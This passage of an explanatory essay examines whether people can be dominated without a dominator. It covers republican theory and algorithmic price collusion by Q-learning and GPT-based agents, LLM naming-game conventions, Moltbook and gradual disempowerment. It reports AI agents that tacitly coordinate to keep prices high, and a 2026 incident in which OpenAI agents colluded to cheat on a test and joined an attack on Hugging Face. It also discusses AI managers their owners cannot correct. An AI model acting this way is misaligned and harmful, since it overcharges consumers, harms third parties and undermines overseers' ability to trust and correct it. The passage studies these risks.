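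Similar programs can produce this result without any company becoming stricter. If five companies each reject one applicant in five and their choices are unrelated, all five will reject only about one applicant in 3,000 (0.2 to the power of 5). If they all reject the same people, all five will reject one applicant in five.

Is anyone dominating this worker, and if so, who?

### Pettit's account

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known living defender of the republican theory of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. According to this theory, a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still not free, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

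In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person's choice if it has the power to interfere with that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say whatever she wants. Domination is most serious when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in her society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Pettit suggests that people are secure enough in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

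The dominator has to be an agent, and it has to know about its power. Groups can be agents too. A town council qualifies because it can work out a plan for almost any danger to the public, and a team of lifeguards qualifies because it has a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. Even a crowd can dominate someone. Pettit describes a newcomer who walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows the others would back him if he told the newcomer to leave, the group dominates the newcomer. If they are just as hostile but don't know they could count on one another, the newcomer is only at risk of domination.

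Pettit insists on this because of an objection from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they got together. If that possibility counted as domination, everyone would always be dominated, and no law could help. Pettit replies that an agent that has power over you now is very different from one that might form.

By this standard, the five companies do not dominate the worker. Each is an agent and knows that it can reject her, but none has the power to shut her out of all five jobs, and they are not acting as a group. That would change if the managers agreed to reject the same people. It might also change if all five bought their program from one supplier that could alter her score whenever it liked, because the supplier would then have a power over her that none of the employers has.

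But her present boss does dominate her, and the rejections strengthen his position because she cannot easily leave. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper, defends Pettit's view along these lines. It replies to the political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who argues that a Roman slave had many masters because ordinary citizens upheld the law of slavery and helped to catch runaways. The paper accepts that these citizens mattered, but as causes of each owner's power over his own slaves. Anyone who objects to that power already has a reason to oppose whatever produces it, without having to count the citizens as dominators too.

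This is convincing while the worker has a boss. If she is unemployed, the five rejections hurt her more, but they don't increase any boss's power. At most, the theory then implies that her need for work leaves her open to the next employer who wants to exploit it.

### Do institutions dominate?

Pettit's critics think he looks for the dominator in the wrong place. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) considers a robber who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, since the victim is at the robber's mercy. Gädeke thinks it depends on the society. If the police would arrest the robber, he has power only while he is lucky enough to avoid them. But in a sexist society where men can rob women and get away with it, he dominates the women he notices in the park. He does not dominate the men, although he could shoot them just as easily, because law and custom don't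 support him against them. His power over the women partly depends on what Gädeke calls peripheral agents, people who never meet the women, such as police officers who ignore complaints.

Gädeke also describes a woman in the same society who avoids men altogether, and lives and works only with other women. No particular man has power over her. Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination, but Gädeke thinks she already suffers "systemic domination", because the society's customs deny her an equal say in how others may treat her. Gädeke does not believe that a system can dominate people by itself, since customs last only because many people keep acting on them.

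For Gädeke, it would matter why the programs mark the worker down. Women do most of the unpaid care in many countries, and employers may widely regard a gap between jobs as a sign of unreliability. If so, the five rankings are part of a pattern that lowers the standing of a whole group, and she suffers systemic domination. If the programs had instead marked her down for a meaningless quirk, such as the typeface of her application, she would be just as stuck. But no custom would mark people like her as inferior, so she would have much less to complain about on Gädeke's account. This is a weakness when the account is applied to software, because programs can sort people by patterns that no society has noticed.

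Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery itself dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. He thinks the usual picture of one person with power over another misdescribes even these standard cases. On this view, the warehouse worker does not have to identify a person who dominates her, because the hiring system does, together with the laws that let employers rely on it.

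An example by the political theorist Frank Lovett counts against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* quotes his description of a country whose law allows people to own slaves, although there are none. Some people later import slaves, and eventually they free them all. Lovett expects readers to agree that domination existed only in the middle period, though the law never changed. He concludes that the law made domination possible but did not dominate anyone. A defender of Hasan could answer that an institution is more than a law, and that slavery did not exist as an institution until someone owned a slave.

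Nicholas Vrousalis offers a compromise in *The Capitalist Cage* (2021). He argues that structural domination involves three roles: a dominator, a dominated person, and a regulator, which is anyone or anything that helps maintain the dominator's power. A police officer who returns a runaway slave is a regulator, and so is a custom of looking the other way. Regulators don't need to share an intention with the dominator or with one another. The five companies fit this description well, because their refusals keep the worker dependent on her boss even if they have never heard of him. Vrousalis gives them a more definite role than Pettit does. But his theory still requires a dominator, because without the boss only regulators are left.

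### Domination by an unorganised group

Miikka Jaarte goes further than Vrousalis and argues, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, that people can dominate someone together without forming a group agent. In his example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, and Bart fishes downstream. Waste from either plant alone would be harmless, but the two would combine into a poison that kills the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will dump their waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. Bart has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them.

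Neither owner could have made Bart pay if the other had behaved differently, so on Pettit's account nobody dominates him. Jaarte replies that if Alice and Andy had planned it together, Bart would have the same choices, depend just as much on people he cannot hold to account, and have the same reason to feel that he was not a free person.

Jaarte says that an identifiable but unorganised group dominates someone when its members share a tendency to behave in a way that interferes with her basic liberties and that she cannot control. The members must actually have this tendency, but they need not act on it. A master, for example, dominates a slave even if he never gives an order. People who merely could start behaving alike do not dominate anyone. If they did, every possible crowd would dominate everyone, which is the problem Pettit faces. The dependence must also be one-sided, so if Bart could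 threaten the owners' livelihoods in return, they would not dominate him.

Jaarte's main concern is investment. Suppose a new government promises higher taxes on companies, and hundreds of investors separately decide to move their money abroad. No single investor has much effect, but together they would cause a recession, so the government drops its plans. Jaarte cites François Mitterrand's government in France, which reversed many of its economic policies in the early 1980s partly because of capital flight.

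His account also fits the warehouse worker. The five employers all tend to reject people with low scores, which takes away her chance of another job. She cannot make them consider her interests, and she has no similar power over them.

A company might reply that it has no choice, because it would lose money if it hired people its competitors avoided. *Up Close and Personal* takes this kind of excuse seriously. If a kidnapper forces a man at gunpoint to guard a prisoner, the man does not dominate the prisoner, because the decision isn't his. Jaarte disagrees about competition, because he cares whether the victim can control the power, and she may be unable to do so even when those who hold it have no reasonable alternative.

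Jaarte's examples are far from control without a ruler. Either plant owner could spare Bart, and any of the five employers could end the worker's trouble by hiring her. If a million people had the same gap in their records, no single company could employ them all, but a parliament could forbid employers from counting the gap against them.

### The difference between injustice and bad luck

An account of domination that does not require a dominator may count every hardship as domination. A farmer who loses his crop to a drought is also stuck, and he has no one to appeal to. If the worker has a grievance that the farmer lacks, the account's defenders have to explain why.

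Jaarte answers with the example of a crowd that rushes out of a building after a fire alarm and injures a man in a wheelchair. Perhaps nobody was careless or to blame. But Jaarte argues that the injury, unlike a natural disaster, is an avoidable result of what people did, so a just society should try to prevent such injuries and compensate the victims. This distinction is not very clear, because a society can also avoid much of the harm of a drought by building reservoirs, and a traffic jam is entirely the result of what people do. His other conditions help more, because they require an identifiable group with much greater power than its victim.

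These conditions also limit his account. He accepts that an economic crisis caused by the choices of millions of companies, consumers and voters need not dominate anyone. If the worker's low scores came from thousands of small programs that all used one another's results, it would be hard to say who belonged to the group, and Jaarte might have to agree with Pettit that nobody was dominating her.

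Pettit thinks such a person can still have a complaint. If a new technology makes people's skills worthless without anyone intending it, he considers it unjust for the state to leave them without help. The state did not cause the problem, but it can put it right. In his view, a complaint of injustice must always be addressed to somebody, but that may be a bystander who is able to help. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and Jaarte is happy for sceptics to call his cases "quasi-domination".

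But the disagreement would be about more than words if no bystander could help. Pettit's unemployed workers can complain to a state. If no state or other body could end or soften a worldwide arrangement, the people living under it would have nobody to complain to. That makes it hard to see how Pettit could call their situation unjust, except by blaming those who had let it develop. Hasan could still say that the arrangement dominated them, and so could Gädeke if it systematically gave some people a lower standing than others.

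### Control through networks

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that a new kind of power was replacing an older one. The older kind worked through closed places such as schools, factories and prisons, where supervisors trained people to behave. The new kind follows people wherever they go and keeps adjusting what they may do. Deleuze borrowed an example from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card that might not work on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the computer that tracks everyone and determines who may pass matters more than the barrier.

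Deleuze did not say who runs this computer. A city council or police force might, and because it could change the settings, it would be a ruler in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere in the essay he names corporations as the main power in the new society and marketing as their tool. His theory describes a new method of control much better than it shows that nobody is in charge.

The media theorist Alexander Galloway makes a stronger case in *Protocol* (2004). No headquarters enforces the internet's shared rules for sending packets, but a computer that doesn't follow them cannot exchange messages with the others. Galloway concludes that control persists in networks without a centre, because the rules that make such networks possible are themselves a form of control. He argues that the internet depends both on these rules and on the hierarchy of the Domain Name System.

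The packet rules have no governing body comparable to ICANN. The engineers who wrote them can publish new rules but cannot make anyone adopt them. They published a replacement for the internet's older addressing scheme in the 1990s, but tens of thousands of networks were still using the old scheme in 2026, and nobody can end its use simply by deciding to.

It is much less clear that the packet rules dominate anyone. Gädeke points out that a language also has rules that everyone must follow to be understood, but usually doesn't empower some speakers at the expense of others. The packet rules are similar because they apply equally to everyone and leave people free to send what they like. A protocol would be more troubling if it required every user to prove their identity or pay a fee, and then somebody would probably be collecting the information or the money.

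Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business, describes a system of control whose owners are easy to identify. She calls it "Big Other", a term she introduced in a 2015 article of that name and developed in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). It is the network of phones, sensors and software that records what people do, predicts what they will do next and nudges them towards behaviour that makes money for someone. The name alludes to Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *1984*, who wanted to control what people believed. Big Other's owners don't care what people believe as long as their behaviour is profitable. One of her examples, taken from Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, is a car that won't start because the driver has missed a payment.

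A lender chose the system and can unlock the car, though the driver may feel ruled by nobody because the car cannot consider excuses. Zuboff describes Big Other as a puppet controlled by companies such as Google and Facebook. Her theory supports the view that networked technology strengthens its owners, so it is not evidence of control without a ruler.

### Blame and resistance

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he takes orders from a bank, which takes orders from the East. The farmer asks who he can shoot, and the driver says there may be nobody.

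Under Pettit's theory, the farmer should keep looking for a culprit, because a bank is a group agent with directors who know what they are doing. This advice is useful when people hide their power behind a procedure, such as when a company blames a decision on its software. If there is no such agent, Pettit would tell people to stop looking for a culprit and change the law. He warns that the urge to blame somebody can distract people from understanding and rebuilding institutions.

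The structural theories suggest other targets. Gädeke's peripheral agents can stop cooperating. The Czech dissident Václav Havel made a similar point in 1978 with his example of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window only to avoid trouble. Each sign helps make the others seem compulsory, so a grocer who takes his down weakens the pressure on his neighbours. This works only if the system depends on people's cooperation. A scoring program keeps ranking applicants whether or not they approve of it, although managers could refuse to use it.

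In Jaarte's unorganised groups, persuading one member is seldom enough because the others carry on as before. He mentions international agreements on economic policy and controls on moving money abroad, which change the conditions for all investors at once. Similarly, the warehouse worker might be better off campaigning for a law on hiring programs than appealing to the five companies one by one.

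These differences affect what people should do. But someone who fears gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces them, can object to that loss without deciding whether it counts as domination.

### Could an AI system be a dominator?

The answer depends on what makes something an agent. Pettit counts any system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its own picture of the world. He does not mention AI here, but his definition does not require a body or feelings, and he already treats states and companies as agents. The five scoring programs would not qualify, because each one only turns an application into a number and does not act to keep anyone out of work. An AI system that ran a warehouse might qualify. If it could change workers' shifts or dismiss them, and altered its plans when they objected,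 it would be pursuing a goal much as Pettit describes.

To dominate people, an AI system would also have to be aware of its power. It is an open question whether software can be aware in the way that people are, but Pettit's reason for the condition is more practical. Someone who does not know that she could interfere is not really able to, just as a visitor to a park cannot use a gun that he doesn't know is in his bag. If all that matters is whether the system takes its own powers into account when it plans, an AI agent could meet the condition without being conscious.

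The company that owns the system would usually still be a dominator, because it sets the goals and can switch the system off. *Up Close and Personal* observes that workers are often subject both to a company's owners and to managers who have some freedom of their own, and an AI manager with similar freedom could be a second dominator. It would become the only one if the owners lost the ability to correct it. It could dominate people even if nobody could blame it. Jaarte describes a gentle giant who lives beside an unprotected village and dominates the villagers because he could crush them, although he has done nothing wrong.

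Kolodny prefers to speak of subordination rather than domination. He thinks subordination can exist only between human beings, so he would presumably look for the people behind an AI system. Gädeke's theory is also about relations between humans, so she sets aside the possibility of a god or an alien powerful enough to need no one's support. An AI system that needed no human cooperation would fall outside her theory for the same reason.

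The philosopher Gwilym David Blunt imagines a case with no living dominator. A legislator sets up an oppressive regime, builds machines to enforce it that nobody can reprogram, and then dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the machines are too simple to be agents, and even the people who benefit from the regime cannot control them, so if this is domination, the system itself must be the dominator. Blunt means the example to show that domination without agents is conceivable but not feasible in the near future. More capable machines would make such a regime easier to build, but they might also be agents in Pettit's sense, in which case the regime would have dominators.

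Whether many AI systems could dominate people collectively depends on whether they form a group. A million AI agents that all turned away the same people for separate reasons would resemble Alice and Andy. For Pettit, they would become a collective dominator only if each expected the others to back it up, like the customers in the café.

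## Do automated systems coordinate without being told to?

In Jaarte's example, the plant owners Alice and Andy made Bart pay without consulting each other. Pricing programs can do something similar to customers. Many airlines, online sellers and petrol stations now let software set their prices. When these programs keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody told them to coordinate, economists call it algorithmic collusion.

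Programs can also coordinate harmlessly, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. Programs that overcharge customers do not necessarily control them, because the customers may be able to shop elsewhere or persuade a government to step in. Coordination, harm and control therefore each require separate evidence.

### How can two programs learn to keep prices high?

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each uses a program to set a high or a low price every morning. Each station's daily profit, in hundreds of euros, depends on both prices.

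| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A charges the low price** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If the stations competed for a single day, A would earn more with the low price whatever B did. It would earn 14 rather than 10 if B charged the high price, and 6 rather than 2 if B charged the low one. The same is true of B, so both would charge the low price and earn 6, and drivers would get cheap petrol.

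But the stations compete every day. Suppose B responds to any price cut with three days of low prices and then returns to the high price. If A cuts its price for one day, it earns 14 that day and 6 on each of the next three, for a total of 32. It would have earned 40 over those four days by keeping its price high.

A program can discover this by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, it keeps a score for every price it might charge in every situation, such as each combination of yesterday's prices. It usually picks the price with the best score, but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates the score of the price it picked:

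new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, a number below 1, sets how much weight it gives to future profits. If δ is 0.95, the score for always charging the high price settles at 200, the value of earning 10 a day for ever. The score for one cut followed by a three-day price war settles at about 193, so the program leaves its price high. It does this without any built-in concept of a cartel and without ever sending its rival a message. If δ were below about 0.54, the losses from the price war would count for less than the gain from the cut, and the program would undercut.

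This example assumes that B already retaliates. When both programs start untrained, each has to learn while the other's behaviour keeps changing, so the calculations above do not guarantee that they will settle on high prices.

### The first experiments and the German petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether automated systems coordinate without being told to in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market where the competitive price was about 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. In their main experiment, the programs gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. Groups of four programs still gained about 56%.

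High prices alone could just mean that the programs had failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. So the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The forced cut lost money, as it would in a cartel that punishes cheats.

The main objection was that learning took far too long. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet competitors it had never practised against. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that competitors could also easily exploit such a program.

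Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react faster to rivals. Stations might buy the software when they expect higher profits anyway, so the economists relied on decisions that chain headquarters made for many stations at once.

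Profit margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with a local competitor. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An early version of the study, from 2020, put this increase at 28% and found that it took about a year to appear. If the software had simply predicted demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. The delay also suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. But the economists could not inspect the software, so they inferred collusion from the changes in margins.

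### Pricing by language models

Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need no long training in a particular market because their developers have already trained them on vast amounts of text. Fish and colleagues put pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano's simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent read the recent prices, its own results and its earlier notes to itself, then wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, explain how demand worked or say that its competitor was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

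The team ran 21 markets with each of two instructions. The first told the agents to do nothing that would undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and earned the two sellers nearly as much profit as a monopolist would have made. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without suspecting that it would affect what customers pay.

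Agents with the instruction about profitability also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against starting a price war. The agent then set a price higher than its original one by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

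Fear of price wars probably explains only part of the high prices. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The agents also retaliated only mildly. For every dollar a competitor had cut, agents given the instruction about profitability lowered their next price by about 10 cents, and agents given the other instruction lowered theirs by about 2 cents.

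The problem persists in more capable models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction about profitability. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47. In a separate study, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. Telling GPT-4 agents to prefer early profits to later ones hardly changed their prices, although it should make a price war less of a deterrent.

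But such collusion may be fragile. When an agent told to protect profitability faced one reminded that low prices sell more, both charged more than the competitive price, but the second agent earned more. Each firm therefore has a reason to give its agent the more competitive instruction, which would lower prices if every firm did it. The simulated market also had only two sellers and no new entrants.

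*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves, although they could not communicate directly. Real firms have begun to use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta and Virgin Atlantic, but offer no evidence that either airline's software colludes.

Algorithmic collusion is hard to prosecute because American antitrust law mainly punishes agreements, and two firms that only watch and follow each other's prices have not made one. Even a careful owner may not notice the problem. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was no.

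### RealPage had a centre

The best-known American case of alleged collusion through software is different. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, claiming that competing landlords gave it confidential information about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. White House economists estimated that year that such software cost tenants in the affected buildings about $70 a month on average. RealPage denied wrongdoing and pointed out that landlords could reject its recommendations.

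The landlords did not have to talk to one another because each of them dealt with RealPage, which also gave the government a company to sue. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The company would stop using landlords' confidential information to recommend current rents to their competitors, and any confidential data it used to train its software would have to be at least a year old.

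A settlement like this would do little about the GPT-4 agents, because no company collected the two sellers' secrets or recommended prices to both. OpenAI supplied the model behind both agents and might be able to train it to compete harder. But that would change how the model behaves for everyone, and sellers could switch to a different one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also jointly produce effects that none of their owners want. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

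Other firms' high-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly tried to resell them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, and prices fell further. In one 14-second period, according to the official report by two American regulators, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index was soon down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day, and shares in some healthy companies briefly sold for a cent.

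Trading in the futures contracts then stopped for five seconds under a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too fast. Buyers returned and the contracts began to recover. Most share prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual shares.

People had some part in the crash beyond starting the programs. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to it.

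The crash hurt investors who sold at the wrong moment, but exchanges had the authority to stop it, and a five-second pause cost them almost nothing. Pricing programs that collude are harder to stop because their prices may look ordinary and no exchange monitors all the programs.

### How do AI agents agree on a convention?

Prices give programs an obvious reason to react to one another. Researchers have also studied whether AI agents can develop a social convention, an arbitrary rule that everybody follows because everybody else does. Their usual method is the naming game, which psychologists and physicists had already used to study people.

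Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, the computer picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a larger group or reward them for group-wide agreement.

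The agents in each group still settled on one letter. With three of the four models, this happened by about the fifteenth round, when each agent had played a few dozen times at most. Groups of up to 200 agents took a similar number of rounds to agree.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. An agent almost always kept its letter after matching its partner, and almost always switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. If one letter happened to get ahead, agents using it matched more often, so more agents adopted it. The network effect helps a popular messaging service in much the same way.

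### Group biases and small minorities

Groups favoured M, although two equally good letters should each win about half the time. Single agents did not start with this preference. An agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even chance. By its third encounter, the figure had risen to 56.3%.

The difference came from how the model responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent that had the same experiences in the reverse order chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, more of them succeeded with it, and the small bias grew. A developer who tested only new agents would have missed the bias.

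The researchers then tested how firmly a convention held. They let a group settle on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. In earlier experiments with people, a minority of around 25% was enough to tip the group. For language models, the minority needed to change everybody's choice ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

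Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used pairs of words that carry more meaning in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To simulate very large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then had simulated agents follow those probabilities. Talking to one another could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where they had none. For instance, single agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

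Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word, though that threshold ranged from two agents to around 10,000. Size can also prevent agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a different experiment in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a critical size. Some of the large Llama groups in Flint's study also never agreed.

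### Have the models simply read about these experiments?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that language models may have read about the naming game during training and may be reproducing its published results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 published models on the naming game and other social experiments.

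At first, his agents seemed to agree without adjusting to one another. He had shown them all the same ten names in the same order, so they could match simply by sharing a preference. When he gave each agent the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models he compared still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth became unreliable. Ashery and colleagues shuffled their letters from the start, so this flaw does not affect their result.

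Bin Tareaf considers the formation of conventions the only robust finding of those he tested, and regards the rest as exploratory. In one experiment on cooperation, listing two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Laboratory results with one model may therefore be weak evidence about agents that run on another, and even weaker evidence about people.

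These agents harmed no one by agreeing on a letter. A convention like this would matter more if it determined, for example, which job applications hiring agents passed on to managers.

### Who was steering the agents on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened for AI agents on 28 January 2026, giving researchers a much larger population to study outside the laboratory. People were only supposed to watch. The site soon had, by its own count, 1.5 million agents. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and invent a private language, and some posted manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) records that Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site on 10 March.

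People were involved in much of this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, and journalists discovered that a security flaw let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how many agents acted on their own.

Most of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person telling it to post immediately makes them less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score 1.3. He counted a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

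Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked influenced by people, with the rest in between. Li traced six of the site's most famous phenomena to their earliest posts, and none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. He also used a 44-hour shutdown as a check. Every owner had to reconnect their agents afterwards, so agents whose owners were paying attention should have returned first. Agents with irregular timing were heavily overrepresented among those that returned in the first six hours.

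The timing of an agent's posts doesn't show who chose its opinions, though. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be repeating what its owner wanted, and technical problems can make an independent agent post irregularly. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) also notes that Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post. Li's figures are therefore best read as a rough estimate of how often people intervened directly.

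### Attention and influence on Moltbook

Attention on Moltbook became extremely unequal within days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,083 accounts during the first 12 days and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early received far more upvotes, partly because they had more time to collect them. Only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors went both ways.

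A few accounts also produced a large share of the content. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the site intervened and 0.5% afterwards. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports 6,384 posts by one author in 15 days, or more than 400 a day.

It is less clear that popular agents changed what others wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no lasting leaders emerged and that agents mostly kept writing in their own way, whatever feedback they received. By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, gradually adopted the habits of the communities they joined, and objected when others departed from them.

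The two results may be partly compatible, since an agent can copy a community's posting style without adopting anyone's views. But they show that upvote counts are poor evidence of power, because an account may attract nearly all the attention on a site without being able to make any person or machine do anything.

### From coordination to control over people

Agents can also coordinate in ways that harm others. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately helped one another cheat in a test. Greenblatt also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that one agent directed a significant share of the research into cheating.

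The evidence for harmful coordination is fairly good, at least in simulated markets, on financial exchanges and in this one incident. The German study suggests that drivers have also paid more because of it. But nobody has yet shown that automated systems exercise lasting control over people without a ruler. A driver may be unable to avoid two colluding petrol stations, but either station's owner could switch off the program. Moltbook's operators took the site offline in its first week, and OpenAI could halt its agents.

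Whether anyone can intervene depends heavily on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation runs all the agents, as OpenAI did, and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations let their agents meet under agreed rules, for example in an online marketplace, and each controls only its own. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

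The open internet comes closest to the conditions for control without a ruler, but it is also where researchers know least. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how agents that handle social welfare might come to score citizens even though nobody designed a scoring system. The authors constructed this scenario from existing research and do not claim that it has happened. A court or parliament that found out about such scoring could presumably still forbid it. Stopping it would be harder if the scores came from thousands of agents with different owners in different countries, because the court or parliament would first have to work out which agents to stop.

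## Could people lose control of society without anyone taking it?

Even if a parliament could find thousands of AI agents it wanted to stop, the country's companies, government offices and police might no longer be able to work without them. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any seizure of power. It could happen even if the AI systems don't coordinate and each does what its owner asked.

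Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that this could happen. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
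3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and political influence can bring in money.
6. If all these systems go wrong together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

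Much AI safety research is about making each AI system do what its developers intend, which researchers call alignment. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because people could still lose their influence even if every system followed its instructions.

### Why do institutions serve people?

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may have more influence, though less visibly, because institutions need their work. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers must still pay them enough to come back tomorrow. A dictator can cancel elections, but he needs farmers, tax collectors and soldiers who will obey him, so he cannot treat all of them too badly. If machines could do all this work, both men would lose their main reason to keep other people fed and reasonably content. This reason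 is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Relying on human labour has not stopped governments from seizing property and committing genocide. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this reliance set limits, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

### The economy

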